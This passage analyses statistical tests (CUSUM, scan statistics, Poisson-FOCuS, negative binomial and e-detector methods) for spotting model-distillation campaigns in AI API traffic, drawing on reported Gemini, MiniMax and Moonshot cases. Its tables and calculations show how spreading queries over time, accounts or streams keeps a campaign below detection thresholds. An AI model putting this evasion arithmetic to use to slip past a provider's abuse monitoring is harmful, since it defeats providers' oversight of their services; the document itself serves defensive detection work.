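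Naus's formula covers one window length at a time. For a scan over many lengths, the simplest safe threshold comes from adding up the false-alarm probabilities of all the windows. With m windows and an acceptable overall false-alarm probability α, a threshold of ln(m/α) is always high enough. It is often higher than necessary, because overlapping windows contain mostly the same queries and their counts tend to be high together.

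Simulation takes the overlap into account. A computer simulates thousands of months of Poisson counts at the baseline rate, records the highest score in each, and sets the threshold at the level that only 1% of the months exceed. But a provider that wants only one false alarm in a million account-months must simulate many millions of them or extrapolate from fewer.

Martin Kulldorff, a biostatistician, used simulation in *A Spatial Scan Statistic* (1997), which searches a map for clusters of disease by trying circles of every size. His score compares each window with the rest of the data instead of with a baseline known in advance:

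C · ln(C/B) + (N − C) · ln((N − C)/(N − B))

N is the total count and B is the window's proportional share of it. This formula gives nearly the same score as the earlier one if the window is a small part of the total. When the window is a large part, the burst's own queries raise the baseline and lower the score. In the seven-hour example, hours 3 to 5 contain 60 of the 100 queries, compared with a proportional share of 43, and the score drops from 11.6 nats to 5.9.

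Kulldorff tests the significance of the highest score by ranking it among the highest scores of random datasets with the same total. With 999 random datasets, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001, which is too coarse for a provider that tests 100,000 accounts a day. In 2001 he adapted the method to repeated surveillance. His version considers only clusters that reach up to the present, since health officials cannot act on an outbreak that has ended, and it corrects for the analyses of earlier periods. An API provider also needs to find bursts that are still under way and to correct for repeated testing.

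A single threshold for all lengths also favours short bursts over long ones. A year contains 8,760 separate one-hour windows but only twelve of 30 days, so short windows produce most of the high scores that arise by chance, which raises the threshold for longer ones too. *Optimal detection of a jump in the intensity of a Poisson process* (Rivera and Walther, 2012) corrects for this by taking the square root of the score and subtracting a penalty that is larger for shorter windows. In the paper's simulations, this penalised scan outperformed the standard one.

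*Calibrating the scan statistic with size-dependent critical values* (2021) explains that the square root of twice the score behaves roughly like a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. For 60 queries against an expected 30 it is 4.8, which corresponds to a probability of about one in 1.4 million, close to the exact figure. The usual calculation, (60 − 30)/√30, gives 5.5 standard deviations and a probability of one in 46 million, which is far too small. A common form of the penalty is √(2·ln(e·T/w)). Over a year it is 4.5 for a one-hour window and 2.6 for a 30-day window, so a month-long campaign can set off the alarm at almost two standard deviations less than a one-hour spike.

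### From one design rate to all of them

A CUSUM test assumes the size of the rise but not its length, while a single-window test assumes the length but not the size. For the window with 60 queries against a baseline of 30, a CUSUM designed for a doubling accumulates the full 11.6 nats. One designed for a 50% rise accumulates 9.3 nats, and one designed for a 10% rise only 2.7. One designed for four times the baseline gets a negative total, so it misses the rise.

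Ward, Dilillo and colleagues (2022) prove in *Poisson-FOCuS* that for every fixed-window test, some CUSUM design with the same threshold catches everything the window test catches. They also prove that whenever any CUSUM reaches a threshold, some window ending at that moment has a score at least as high. Scanning all windows that end now is therefore the same as running a CUSUM for every possible design rate at once.

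This is the generalised likelihood ratio test, "generalised" because it replaces each unknown quantity with the value that fits the data best. Romano, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *focus and focus-cpt*, define a version that also treats the baseline as unknown. It compares how well the data fit the best single rate for the whole history and the best pair of rates, one before the change and one after.

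A burst scores lower when the provider has to estimate the account's baseline. Suppose an account sends 40 queries an hour for three hours. Against a known baseline of 20 an hour, the score is 23.2 nats. If the provider estimates the baseline from the previous 24 hours, which averaged 20 an hour, the score is 20.0 nats. With only the previous three hours, at the same rate, it is 10.2 nats. Estimating the baseline this way suits fairly new accounts, which have some history but not enough for a reliable baseline.

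The full test scores every possible starting hour of a burst, so the amount of computation grows with the length of the record. After a year of hourly counts, each account has 8,760 possible starting hours, so testing 100,000 accounts requires computing 876 million scores every hour.

Tze Leung Lai, a Stanford statistician whose work Tartakovsky, Bartroff and colleagues review in *Change, dependence, and discovery* (2025), studied tests that save computation by looking back only w hours, and how small w can be before they lose power. *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* (2022) gives his conditions. For an average run length γ and a rise with relative entropy I, the window must be longer than ln(γ)/I, roughly the detection delay of a CUSUM designed for that rise. With a shorter window, the test discards old evidence before enough new evidence has come in.

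The other condition is that ln(w) is small compared with ln(γ). Each hour the test has w chances of a false alarm, which raises the threshold by up to ln(w). If this increase is small, the test is nearly as fast as a CUSUM designed for the new rate.

With one false alarm a day across 100,000 accounts, the window must exceed 25 hours to catch a rise from 20 queries an hour to 25, or about 32 hours once the allowance for w raises the threshold from 14.7 to about 18.2 nats. For a rise from 20 to 21, it must be about 870 hours, or five weeks. At 30 queries an hour, the higher threshold lengthens the estimated delay from 6.8 hours, for the CUSUM designed for that rate, to 8.4, a modest increase given that the scan doesn't require guessing the rate.

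### Poisson-FOCuS

Ward and colleagues developed a way to search all the windows with little computation, for satellites that look for gamma-ray bursts. These flashes from distant stars last between a fraction of a second and a few minutes, and a small satellite has very little computing power to pick them out from a steady background of photons. The provider's problem has the same form, with queries in place of photons.

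Earlier satellites used a grid of window lengths, typically 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on times the shortest. A burst whose length falls between two of these scores lower than it would in a window of its own length. In the first four years of the Fermi satellite's burst monitor, 135 of its 953 detections came from timescales that an older mission's software had not covered.

Poisson-FOCuS keeps a list of possible starting hours and, for each, the actual and expected counts since that hour. It saves work by discarding starting hours that can never give the strongest evidence of a burst. It discards a later start if the average rate since then is no higher than the average between an earlier start and the later one. The window from the earlier start is then longer, and its average rate is at least as high. New queries add equally to both windows, so the later start will never give stronger evidence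 than the earlier one.

In the seven-hour example, the algorithm ignores hour 1, which was below the baseline, and adds hours 2, 3 and 4 as possible starts because each was busier than the average before it. It doesn't add hour 5, which had 19 queries, fewer than hour 4. The best of the three possible starts at that point is hour 3, which gives the score of 11.6. After the quiet sixth hour, the average since hour 4 falls to 16.7 queries an hour, below the average of 17 since hour 3, so the algorithm permanently removes hour 4.

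Ward and colleagues prove that after T periods the list contains on average between ln(T)/2 and (ln(T) + 1)/2 candidate start times. For a year of hourly counts that is about five, compared with 14 windows in a doubling grid and 8,760 in a full search. The algorithm still gives exactly the same result as the full search. In one simulated run, a background of two counts per period doubled after period 50, and the algorithm, with a threshold of 12.5 nats, raised the alarm at period 67. Dividing the threshold by the relative entropy, 0.77 nats per period, gives a predicted delay of 16 periods.

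They also ran it on eight days of data from Fermi. It found all six gamma-ray bursts that the satellite's own software had detected, one event that matched a candidate in a catalogue of missed bursts, and one uncertain event that was not in any catalogue. The test was small, but it used real counts with an estimated, changing background, which is closer to API traffic than a simulation is.

The method comes from an algorithm for normally distributed data, which *Fast Online Changepoint Detection via Functional Pruning CUSUM statistics* (2021) introduced and applied to measurements from Amazon's cloud servers. Ward and Eckley (2023), in *A Constant-per-Iteration Likelihood Ratio Test for Online Changepoint Detection*, then showed that the same rule for discarding starts works for other distributions, and reduced the average computation per update to a constant. The software package by Romano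 and colleagues includes the Poisson version in R and Python. The computation is therefore small enough for a provider to run a full scan of every account.

### The smallest excess a scan can detect

The score formula also shows how few extra queries a scan can notice. Write the count as C = B + E, where E is the excess. When E is small compared with B, expanding the logarithm turns the score into

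E²/(2B)

plus smaller terms. Setting this equal to the threshold t gives the minimum detectable excess:

E ≈ √(2·B·t)

A closer approximation adds t/3, which matters only for small counts. An excess of exactly this size triggers the alarm about half the time, because the ordinary traffic in the window may be above or below its average. Catching nine campaigns out of ten requires an excess about 1.3·√B queries larger.

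The calculations below use a threshold of 15 nats. With hourly checks for a year over 14 window lengths, each double the last, the chance of a false alarm is at most 3.8%, provided that the traffic is Poisson and the baseline is exactly right. The table applies this threshold to two assumed streams, one of 10 million queries a day and one of 10,000.

| Window | Minimum detectable excess, 10 million a day | Minimum detectable excess, 10,000 a day |
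|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 17,000 (0.17%) | 550 (5.5%) |
| 30 days | 95,000 (0.03%) | 3,000 (1%) |
| 365 days | 330,000 (0.009%) | 10,500 (0.3%) |

The minimum detectable excess grows with the square root of the window. A steady number of extra queries per day therefore eventually becomes detectable, while a campaign of fixed size is harder to detect the longer it lasts. In the larger stream, 100,000 prompts spread evenly over D days have a total score of about 500/D nats.

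| Duration of the 100,000 prompts | Extra queries per day | Total score | Average time to alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 100,000 | 500 nats | 43 minutes |
| 10 days | 10,000 | 50 nats | 3 days |
| 30 days | 3,300 | 16.7 nats | 27 days |
| 365 days | 270 | 1.4 nats | none |

A scan would easily detect the campaign if the 100,000 prompts were sent in a day. If they were spread over a month, it would detect the campaign about 60% of the time, and only after the collectors had most of what they wanted. Over a year, the campaign would be hidden. The boundary between detectable and hidden is about 33 days, so if Google's figure of 100,000 prompts covers most of a quarter, a count of all the traffic in a stream this size would not have found the campaign.

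Even the 30-day figure requires the provider to know its expected traffic to within 0.03%, and no growing service can predict its customers' demand that well. Ward and colleagues warn that a small, constant error in the background shows up in the algorithm as a faint burst over a long period. In their example, the background estimate lagged behind a slow rise in the true background, which produced large false peaks. In a stream of 10 million queries a day, a baseline 1% too low creates a false excess of 100,000 queries daily, as many as the entire Gemini campaign.

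Their remedy is to set a minimum intensity and discard every starting time whose evidence supports only weaker rises. To stop a steady 1% error from accumulating, the provider must set that minimum at a rise of about 2%. The 100,000 prompts then build up a score only if they arrive in less than a day. Day-to-day variation in demand makes the problem worse, as the surge after a model release will show.

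### Narrow streams and more tests

The same 100,000 prompts would stand out in a stream of 10,000 queries a day even if they were spread over a year. They would add 274 queries a day, and a scan with a threshold of 15 nats would raise the alarm after about four days. Errors in the baseline also matter less in a narrow stream, since a 1% error in this one is only 100 queries a day.

Dividing 10 million queries a day into 1,000 equal streams, for example by region and type of customer, reduces the minimum detectable excess 32-fold because each stream has a lower baseline. It also creates 1,000 chances of a false alarm, so the threshold must rise by ln(1,000), or 6.9 nats, to keep the overall chance the same. The higher threshold raises the minimum detectable excess by only 21%.

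The gain depends on the campaign staying within one stream. If it is spread over several, each contains only part of the excess. The table shows this trade-off over 30 days.

| Division of 10 million queries a day | Threshold, nats | Minimum detectable excess in one stream | Streams over which 100,000 prompts remain detectable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 stream | 15.0 | 95,000 | 1 |
| 10 streams | 17.3 | 32,000 | up to 3 |
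| 100 streams | 19.6 | 10,800 | up to 9 |
| 1,000 streams | 21.9 | 3,600 | up to 27 |
| 100,000 accounts | 26.5 | 410 | up to 245 |

At the finest level, an account with 100 queries a day (assumed) can exceed its baseline by about 400 queries a month without an alarm. A campaign that uses a few hundred accounts in the same region escapes the account test, but the test on that region's stream may catch it. The provider can test all five levels at once, but this divides the false-alarm allowance by five, which adds ln(5), or 1.6 nats, to each threshold. The minimum detectable excess for the whole stream then rises from 95,000 to just under 100,000, almost exactly the size of the Gemini campaign. To detect a campaign that is thin at all five levels, the provider needs tests that search through groups of accounts.

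Adding the logarithm of the number of streams to the threshold guards against the worst case, in which every new stream brings new chances of a false alarm. Real streams may need a smaller increase. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, studies detectors that examine what accounts ask and derives a similar rule, in which the threshold rises with the number of groups of ordinary users. In the study's chat logs, however, the threshold of the best-calibrated detector stayed flat as the number of users grew. That detector used topic scores, not query counts, so the result doesn't carry over directly, but it is a reason to calibrate on past traffic before adding the full logarithm.

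The Gemini campaign concentrated on languages other than English, so request counts by language may be useful streams to monitor. For any language that is rare in Gemini's traffic, the count would have had a much smaller baseline than the total. A provider can sort requests by language automatically, although this means processing their text.

The other feature was the instruction about the language of Gemini's thinking. Suppose ordinary customers used such a sentence once every ten days, for an expected count of 0.1 per day. Ten requests containing it in one day would score 10·ln(100) − 9.9, or about 36 nats. That would exceed even a threshold of 28.8, which includes an extra ln(1,000,000) to allow for counting a million different phrases. Ten prompts out of 100,000 would then be enough for an alarm, which would explain how Google could detect the campaign in "real time". The count works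 only if the wording stays the same and the provider either has the phrase on its list already or uses software that picks out repeated phrases as they appear.

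## A surge on the day of a model release: MiniMax's switch and overdispersed counts

Anthropic attributed over 13 million of the exchanges it reported in February 2026 to a single campaign by the Chinese AI company MiniMax. The operators targeted Claude's skill at agentic coding and tool use. Anthropic detected the campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training, and checked the campaign's timing against MiniMax's public product roadmap. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, the operators moved nearly half their traffic to it within 24 hours.

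These figures come from Anthropic, which did not say how long the campaign lasted, how many accounts it used, or whether Anthropic was already watching the accounts when they switched. If we assume the campaign lasted 65 days, it averaged 200,000 exchanges a day, and just under 100,000 a day moved to the new model.

An account can move queries from one model to another without changing its total. If it sent 20 queries an hour to the old model and now sends 10 to each, a CUSUM test on its total won't detect the change. Counting by account and model does show the switch, because the new model's count goes from zero to 10. But the count also rises from zero for every developer who tries the new model on its first day, and the new model has no baseline yet.

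There is little published evidence on how ordinary customers behave on release days. *FineServe* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a study of a commercial marketplace for AI models, says that a release can quickly re-route traffic and cause surges, but it does not measure one. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) found that customers kept using older versions of open-weight models after newer ones came out. If most businesses switch slowly, an account that moves half its traffic in a day stands out. However, Li, He and colleagues warn that their data do not show how fast customers migrate.

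A sudden rise in the number of accounts using one model is also ambiguous. Nixon, Durbin and colleagues (2026), in *A Year in LLM Serving*, plotted a month of activity on a popular model and saw little at first, then many users becoming active in the same period. They suggest that the cause may be related accounts or coordinated applications, such as several accounts that share traffic to stay under platform limits. A new release, or a popular app that adopts the model, could produce the same pattern.

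### How requests to AI models arrive

Every threshold so far assumes that requests arrive independently at a steady rate. Researchers can check this assumption using request traces, which log each request's arrival time and length. One common measure is the coefficient of variation of the gaps between requests (their standard deviation divided by their mean). It equals 1 for Poisson arrivals and exceeds 1 when requests come in bursts.

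*BurstGPT* (Wang, Kang and colleagues, 2024) records 10.31 million requests over 213 days to a regional service with more than 3,000 users, built on Microsoft's Azure OpenAI platform. Chat traffic rose in working hours and fell at night and at weekends. API traffic, over nine-tenths of the total, did not follow this pattern and came in dense, irregular bursts, which Wang and colleagues think may be automated. The burstiness changed sharply from one 20-minute window to the next.

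*ServeGen* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) used a much larger sample, 3.54 billion requests to twelve models over four months on Alibaba's cloud. Traffic peaked in the afternoon and dropped in the early morning. Arrivals were often, but not always, burstier than Poisson. The largest general-purpose model had bursty traffic on Monday and Tuesday and steady traffic by Thursday, while a role-playing model's traffic stayed steady throughout the one day examined. Arrivals at two reasoning models were roughly Poisson over short periods, although their rate still varied with the time of day. This should help detection a little, since several collectors wanted reasoning.

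Xiang and colleagues also found that 29 of 2,412 clients sent 90% of the requests in one model's traffic, and that changes in the rates of a few top clients explained most of the changes in the total. A large total therefore varies more, relative to its size, than it would if the requests came from many small independent customers.

Nixon and colleagues published a year-long log of 6.12 billion requests from 314,970 users. Most models in it had a coefficient of variation above 1, and busy periods tended to follow busy periods. When a user sent consecutive requests to the same model, about half came within a tenth of a second of the previous one and around 80% within ten seconds. These figures show that requests come in runs, but heavy users dominate them, so they don't describe a typical small account. If an account sent requests independently at a rate of 20 an hour, only about 5% of its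 gaps would be under ten seconds.

The Azure traces can be used to measure variation over longer windows. Microsoft released a sample from two services on a single day in November 2023, and the Azure sample for 2024 covers 10 to 19 May. Using a week-long Azure trace, *DualScale* (2026) reports a normalised variance of about 0.7 for windows of 1,000 to 10,000 seconds. If this is the variance divided by the squared mean, as is usual, the standard deviation was about 84% of the mean. Poisson arrivals at one request a second would give a normalised variance of 0.001 or less. Much of the 0.7 comes from the daily cycle, which a provider can predict, so less variation would remain after correcting for it. According to *AGFT* (2025), the traces record only the time and token counts of each request, so they cannot show how individual customers vary.

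Vern Paxson and Sally Floyd found the same problem in 24 traces of internet traffic in *Wide-Area Traffic: The Failure of Poisson Modeling* (1995). Sessions that people started, such as remote logins, arrived like a Poisson process with a fixed rate for each hour, but the packets within a login session were much burstier than a Poisson model predicts. An API provider's counts would be closer to Poisson if it counted sessions instead of requests. However, a session with 5,000 requests would then count the same as one with five, so the data would no longer show the high volume that marks a distillation campaign.

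### The negative binomial model

The simplest model of overdispersed counts lets the rate itself vary. Each hour, draw a rate at random from a gamma distribution, a bell-like curve with a long right tail, and then draw a Poisson count at that rate. The result is the negative binomial distribution. *Evidence synthesis for count distributions based on heterogeneous and incomplete aggregated data* (2013) derives it this way for medical event counts. With mean m and a dispersion parameter r, its variance is

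m + m²/r

The first term is the Poisson variance, and the second comes from the changing rate, whose standard deviation is its mean divided by √r. The rate varies more when r is small, and the model approaches the Poisson as r grows. For an account with a baseline of 20 queries an hour and r = 5 (both assumed), the variance is 20 + 400/5 = 100 instead of 20, and the standard deviation is 10 instead of 4.5. Under the Poisson model, an hour with 60 or more queries would occur less than once in a trillion hours. With r = 5, it would occur about once every three weeks.

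The formula also explains why some traffic looks Poisson at one timescale but not at another. The ratio of variance to mean is 1 + m/r, which is close to 1 when the expected count m is tiny. Zhang and colleagues counted requests per millisecond and found clear overdispersion only for the smallest models. The others received too few requests per millisecond for it to show. With an expected count of 20 per hour, the same r of 5 gives a ratio of 5.

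To build a CUSUM, take the log-likelihood ratio of two negative binomial distributions with the same r and means m₀ (the baseline) and m₁ (the raised rate):

ℓ(x) = x · ln[ m₁(r + m₀) / (m₀(r + m₁)) ] − r · ln[ (r + m₁) / (r + m₀) ]

As in the Poisson case, the score is linear in the count. For a rise in the mean from 20 to 30 queries an hour with r = 5, each query adds 0.069 nats, compared with 0.405 under the Poisson model, and each hour subtracts 1.68. An hour with 60 queries scores 2.5 nats instead of 14.3.

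Relative entropy, the average score after the change, falls from 2.16 to 0.39 nats an hour. At the earlier threshold of 14.7 nats, the first-order delay grows from about 7 hours to about 38 hours. The table gives the same calculation for other rates, with each test designed for the rate shown.

| Rate after the change (baseline 20, assumed) | Relative entropy, Poisson | Relative entropy, r = 5 | First-order delay, Poisson | First-order delay, r = 5 |
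|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.58 nats | 0.11 nats | 25 hours | 135 hours |
| 30 | 2.16 | 0.39 | 6.8 hours | 38 hours |
| 40 | 7.73 | 1.28 | 1.9 hours | 11.5 hours |
| 100 | 80.9 | 10.3 | under 1 hour | 1.4 hours |

A fivefold jump is still quick to find, but a 25% rise takes more than five days. Accounts at the peak of the Alibaba campaign, which sent 36 queries an hour each, would have set off the test designed for 30 queries an hour after about 18 hours, up from 3.2. By these first-order estimates, each account would have sent about 660 queries before the alarm, up from about 115.

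When counts are overdispersed, more traffic eventually adds little evidence. Under the Poisson model, an account with a thousand times the queries gives a thousand times the evidence for the same percentage rise. Under the negative binomial model with r fixed, the relative entropy can never exceed r·(ρ − 1 − ln ρ), where ρ is the ratio of the new rate to the old. For a 50% rise and r = 5, that ceiling is 0.47 nats an hour, and an account making 20 queries an hour already gives 0.39.

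### What happens to a Poisson test on such data

If the provider doesn't notice the overdispersion and runs the Poisson CUSUM with its threshold of 14.7, Lorden's bound no longer guarantees an average run length of at least e^14.7 hours, or 274 years. The bound relies on the likelihood ratio averaging exactly 1 while the account behaves normally. For negative binomial counts with r = 5, the Poisson likelihood ratio has an infinite average, because the ratio grows with the hourly count faster than the probability of that count falls.

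A weaker bound survives. Raising the ratio to a small power tames the busy hours, and the power that brings the average back to 1 is the positive solution θ of

r · ln[ 1 − (m₀/r)·((λ₁/λ₀)^θ − 1) ] + θ·(λ₁ − λ₀) = 0

where λ₀ and λ₁ are the 20 and 30 that the Poisson test assumes. For r = 5 the solution is about 0.18. The guaranteed average run length falls from e^h to e^(0.18·h), which at h = 14.7 is only 14 hours.

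The actual average run length is again better than the bound. The Markov chain method, with the range below the threshold divided into six slices and transition probabilities from the negative binomial distribution, gives about 100 hours, or one false alarm per account roughly every four days. With 100,000 such accounts, the provider would get about 1,000 false alarms an hour instead of the one a day it planned for.

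The provider can restore the guarantee by raising the Poisson threshold to 14.7/0.18, or about 82 nats. The first-order delay at 30 queries an hour is then 82/2.16 = 38 hours, the same as for the negative binomial CUSUM. Each hour, both tests add the query count and subtract a reference value of about 24.5, so they are nearly the same test, and the negative binomial model is mainly useful for setting the threshold.

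This requires the dispersion parameter r. *A computationally efficient, high-dimensional multiple changepoint procedure* (2020), which looks for changes in terrorism counts, estimates r from the sample mean and variance, because the more efficient maximum-likelihood estimate is hard to compute quickly and precisely. For a mean of 20 and a variance of 100, this gives 400/80 = 5. A week of hourly counts gives the variance only to within about 14%, so an estimate of r = 6 would not be unusual when the true value is 5. A test designed for r = 6 would then have an exponent of 0.86 instead of 1, and its guaranteed run length would be about a seventh as long.

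Long busy periods are a harder problem. The negative binomial CUSUM assumes that each hour's rate is drawn afresh, but Nixon and colleagues found that busy and quiet periods persist. In the extreme case, an account's rate is drawn once a day and stays the same for all 24 hours. About 8% of days would then have an average high enough to carry the sum from zero past 14.7 within the day, so the account would cause a false alarm at least once every twelve days or so. The hourly counts would have the same mean and variance as before and differ only in their order, so an estimate of r from them would not reveal the change.

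### A floor under detection

Longer windows and better thresholds can't make up for variation that the provider cannot predict. Suppose that after corrections for hour, weekday and growth, the daily total of the earlier stream of 10 million queries a day still has a standard deviation of 5%, or 500,000 queries. The 100,000 queries a day that MiniMax may have moved to the new model are a fifth of that.

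Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 that, for a given false-alarm rate, no test on the same data detects more than the likelihood-ratio test. Here that test flags any day whose total exceeds a limit. If the provider sets the limit so that 1% of ordinary days exceed it, about 1.7% of days with 100,000 extra queries will too, so the campaign is almost undetectable from a single day's total.

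When daily variation is 5%, a permanent addition of 1%, or 100,000 queries a day, yields only 0.02 nats a day. Reaching a threshold of 15 nats therefore takes about 750 days, assuming the daily variations are independent. If they come from demand that drifts over months, waiting may not help at all. Under the Poisson model, the same addition would set off an alarm within the hour. The minimum detectable excess for one day also rises, from 17,000 queries under the Poisson model to about 2.7 million with 5% daily variation.

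The floor is a percentage of the stream, so a campaign's share of the stream's traffic matters more than its size. In a stream of 10,000 queries a day with a standard deviation of 20%, an extra 10,000 queries would be five standard deviations. This is another reason to divide traffic into narrow streams, though small streams tend to vary more.

If many accounts vary independently, their total varies much less, in percentage terms, than any one of them. The concentration that Xiang and colleagues found limits this averaging. Assuming the 29 top clients sent equal amounts and each had r = 5, their combined hourly total would still vary by about 8%. Anything that moves all customers together, such as a model release, doesn't average out.

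### Baselines for the hour and the weekday

The daily cycle is the easiest part of the variation to remove. Suppose an account sends 35 queries an hour for twelve hours and 5 an hour for the other twelve. A Poisson CUSUM with a flat baseline of 20, the account's average, gains 4.2 nats an hour during the busy hours and raises a false alarm every working day after about three and a half hours.

The obvious remedy is a separate baseline for each of the 168 hours of the week, but each baseline gets only one new count a week. If the counts have a standard deviation of 10, the standard error of each baseline after eight weeks is 3.5 queries, or 18% of a baseline of 20. A provider can reduce the error by estimating a common weekly pattern from many accounts and scaling it to each account's average, but this causes false alarms for customers with unusual hours.

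Diane Lambert and Chuanhai Liu developed a method of this type for network operators in *Adaptive Thresholds* (2006). They model each count with a negative binomial distribution whose parameters vary with the time of day and the day of the week. The parameters are updated as new counts come in, so the system needn't store past counts. Each count is converted to a p-value, the probability of a count at least that high, and the alarm depends on a running average of these. A threshold based on p-values means the same at 3 a.m. as at 3 p.m. The drawback of updating is that a slow rise gets absorbed into the baseline.

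How much an API provider would gain depends on its customers. The API traffic in *BurstGPT* had no daily cycle to remove. Zhang and colleagues also found no pronounced cycle in the volume on their marketplace, and attributed this to its customers being spread around the world. A large provider's total traffic may be similarly flat while individual accounts follow office hours.

Growth also makes old baselines wrong. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) reports that usage of OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, grew from around 50 billion to over 250 billion tokens a day over the period it studied. A baseline must follow such growth, but doing so doesn't prepare it for a release day. Releases don't recur weekly, and a provider has too few comparable ones to estimate a release-day pattern.

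### Comparing an account with the total

A surge that affects everyone cancels out if the provider tests each account's share of the traffic instead of its count. If the individual counts are Poisson, then given a total of N queries in an hour and a usual share p, the account's count follows a binomial distribution with mean N·p. If an account normally sends 20 of 10,000 queries and the total doubles on a release day, its expected count rises to 40. If it sends 40, it scores +6.2 nats on the ordinary Poisson CUSUM, which would raise an alarm within three hours. With an expected count of 40 and a design rate of 60, it scores −3.8.

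Public health officials use tests on shares because the number of samples that laboratories receive varies. *Monitoring Count Time Series in R* (2014) describes a CUSUM for shares. It estimates the expected share from 2004 to 2012 data, then monitors 2013 and early 2014 for a doubling of the odds. Where the share varies more than the binomial allows, it uses a beta-binomial model, the equivalent of the negative binomial for counts.

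For the MiniMax switch, the natural quantity to monitor is a group's share of requests to the new model. Suppose ordinary customers moved 20% of their queries on the first day (assumed) and the MiniMax accounts, with 2% of all traffic, moved 50%. The group would send about 100,000 queries to the new model, where its usual share predicts 41,000. A surge shared by all customers can't explain an excess this large. But the provider can only make this comparison if it already knows which accounts belong together, because a single account that moves half its traffic looks like an ordinary early adopter.

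Testing shares has two other drawbacks. A campaign large enough to raise the total also raises the expected count for every account, including those in the campaign. When a few clients dominate the traffic, changes in their volume distort everyone else's share. If one client with a fifth of all traffic doubles its requests, the total grows by 20%, and another account could then send 20% more without its share rising.

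### Two counts that should rise together

A related remedy comes from defences against SYN floods, attacks that exhaust a server by sending requests to open connections (SYN packets) and never completing them. In *Detecting SYN Flooding Attacks* (2002), Haining Wang, Danlu Zhang and Kang Shin ran a CUSUM on the difference between the number of packets that open connections and the number that close them, divided by the average number of closings. A busy hour on a popular website raises both counts, so the difference stays small, while a flood raises only the openings. Their CUSUM subtracts a fixed allowance each period and needs no model of the distribution of either count.

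The method depends on a pair of counts that honest use keeps in balance, and no provider appears to have published such a pair for AI model APIs. New conversations and follow-up requests are a poor candidate because there are too few follow-ups to balance the new conversations. Xiang and colleagues identified only about 189,000 of nearly 2 million requests to one reasoning model as part of multi-turn conversations.

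The provider's cache may offer a better pair of counts. When a request begins with text that the system has recently processed, the provider can reuse the earlier computation. Nixon and colleagues found that most requests reuse either almost none of their text or almost all of it, so a provider could count the two kinds separately without examining what customers write. A collector who sends thousands of unrelated questions would raise only the first count, but so would an honest firm classifying a pile of documents. The test could also miss MiniMax's campaign entirely, because MiniMax wanted agentic coding, which reuses a lot of text.

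### E-detectors

All the tests above need a distribution for normal traffic, if only to set the threshold. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) shows how to guarantee an average run length without one. The counts can depend on each other, and their distribution can change from hour to hour, as long as the provider can state some property that normal traffic always has.

Their method is easiest to follow as a series of bets against the account being normal. Suppose normal traffic has an expected count of at most 20 in every hour, given everything that happened before. A bettor's stake is then multiplied each hour by

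L = 1 + (x − 20)/25

where x is the number of queries. Thirty queries multiply the stake by 1.4, and ten multiply it by 0.6. The multiplier can't go below 0.2, and while the account is normal its average is at most 1, so the bettor cannot expect to profit. To allow for an unknown change point, the bettor adds one new unit before each hour:

M_t = L_t · (M_(t−1) + 1)

The alarm goes off when M reaches γ, the required average run length.

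The bettor puts in one unit an hour and, whatever the stopping rule, can't expect to hold more than the average total put in by the time of stopping. The expected value of M at a false alarm is therefore at most the expected number of hours until it. Since M is at least γ at the alarm, the average time to a false alarm is at least γ. For one false alarm a day across 100,000 accounts, γ is 2.4 million hours, as before.

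The e-detector paper illustrates its method with a basketball team, the Cleveland Cavaliers, whose results are hard to fit to any standard distribution. The only assumptions are that no game ends with a difference of more than 80 points and that a poor team's average point difference is at most −1. With an average run length of at least 1,000 games, the e-detector found an improvement during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned.

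Weaker assumptions make detection slower. For the account that rises from 20 to 30 queries an hour with r = 5, the logarithm of the stake grows by an average of 0.25 nats an hour, compared with 0.39 for the negative binomial CUSUM, so the delay is about 59 hours instead of 38. Dividing by 25 gives a bet that suits this rise, but a provider that doesn't know the new rate has to average several detectors with different bets. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022), a survey, notes that the number of detectors needed depends on the threshold and on the gap between normal and changed traffic. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) derives detectors for bounded quantities and shows that, under certain conditions, their delay is close to the shortest possible when the required run length is large.

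The remaining assumption is too strong for much API traffic. If busy spells last, the expected count after a busy hour is above 20 even without any abuse, and the guarantee fails. The provider can raise the ceiling on the expected count, perhaps to 30 queries an hour, to cover afternoons, busy spells and release days. The guarantee then holds, but the test cannot reliably detect a rise from 20 to 30, because that now counts as normal.

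Requiring a long average run length also limits false alarms only loosely. *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (2026) points out that the requirement constrains only the mean, which leaves room for many false alarms early on. A rule that flagged one new account in a hundred on its first day could still have an average run length of 274 years if it almost never flagged the others. At a service that gains 10,000 accounts a day, that rule would raise 100 false alarms daily from new customers alone. The paper adds limits on the probability of a false alarm by any fixed time. *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* (2026) shows how a provider that restarts its test after each alarm can use one e-detector to control the whole sequence, so that the tenth false alarm comes, on average, no sooner than ten times the required interval.

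## Six requests per account per day: the Moonshot relay and tests across many accounts

In its September report, Anthropic accused Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, of silently passing its own customers' requests to Claude and showing them Claude's answers as Kimi's. An operator that forwards its customers' requests to another company's model is called a relay. Over ten days, Moonshot allegedly relayed almost 300,000 requests through a proxy network of 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. That averages about 56 requests per account, or 5.6 a day.

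Anthropic says Moonshot also saved at least some of these exchanges and extracted Claude's reasoning from them to train its own models. It attributes over 23 million exchanges to the company between May and July, about 250,000 a day, but doesn't say how many accounts were used. The figure of 5.6 a day is an average that covers only Moonshot's exchanges, and each account's total may be higher because the proxy network may have had other customers.

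Moonshot declined to comment, according to NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*. DeepSeek, which Anthropic accuses of the same kind of relaying, did not respond. China's Commerce Ministry had recently said that accusations of industrial-scale distillation by Chinese companies had "no factual or legal basis".

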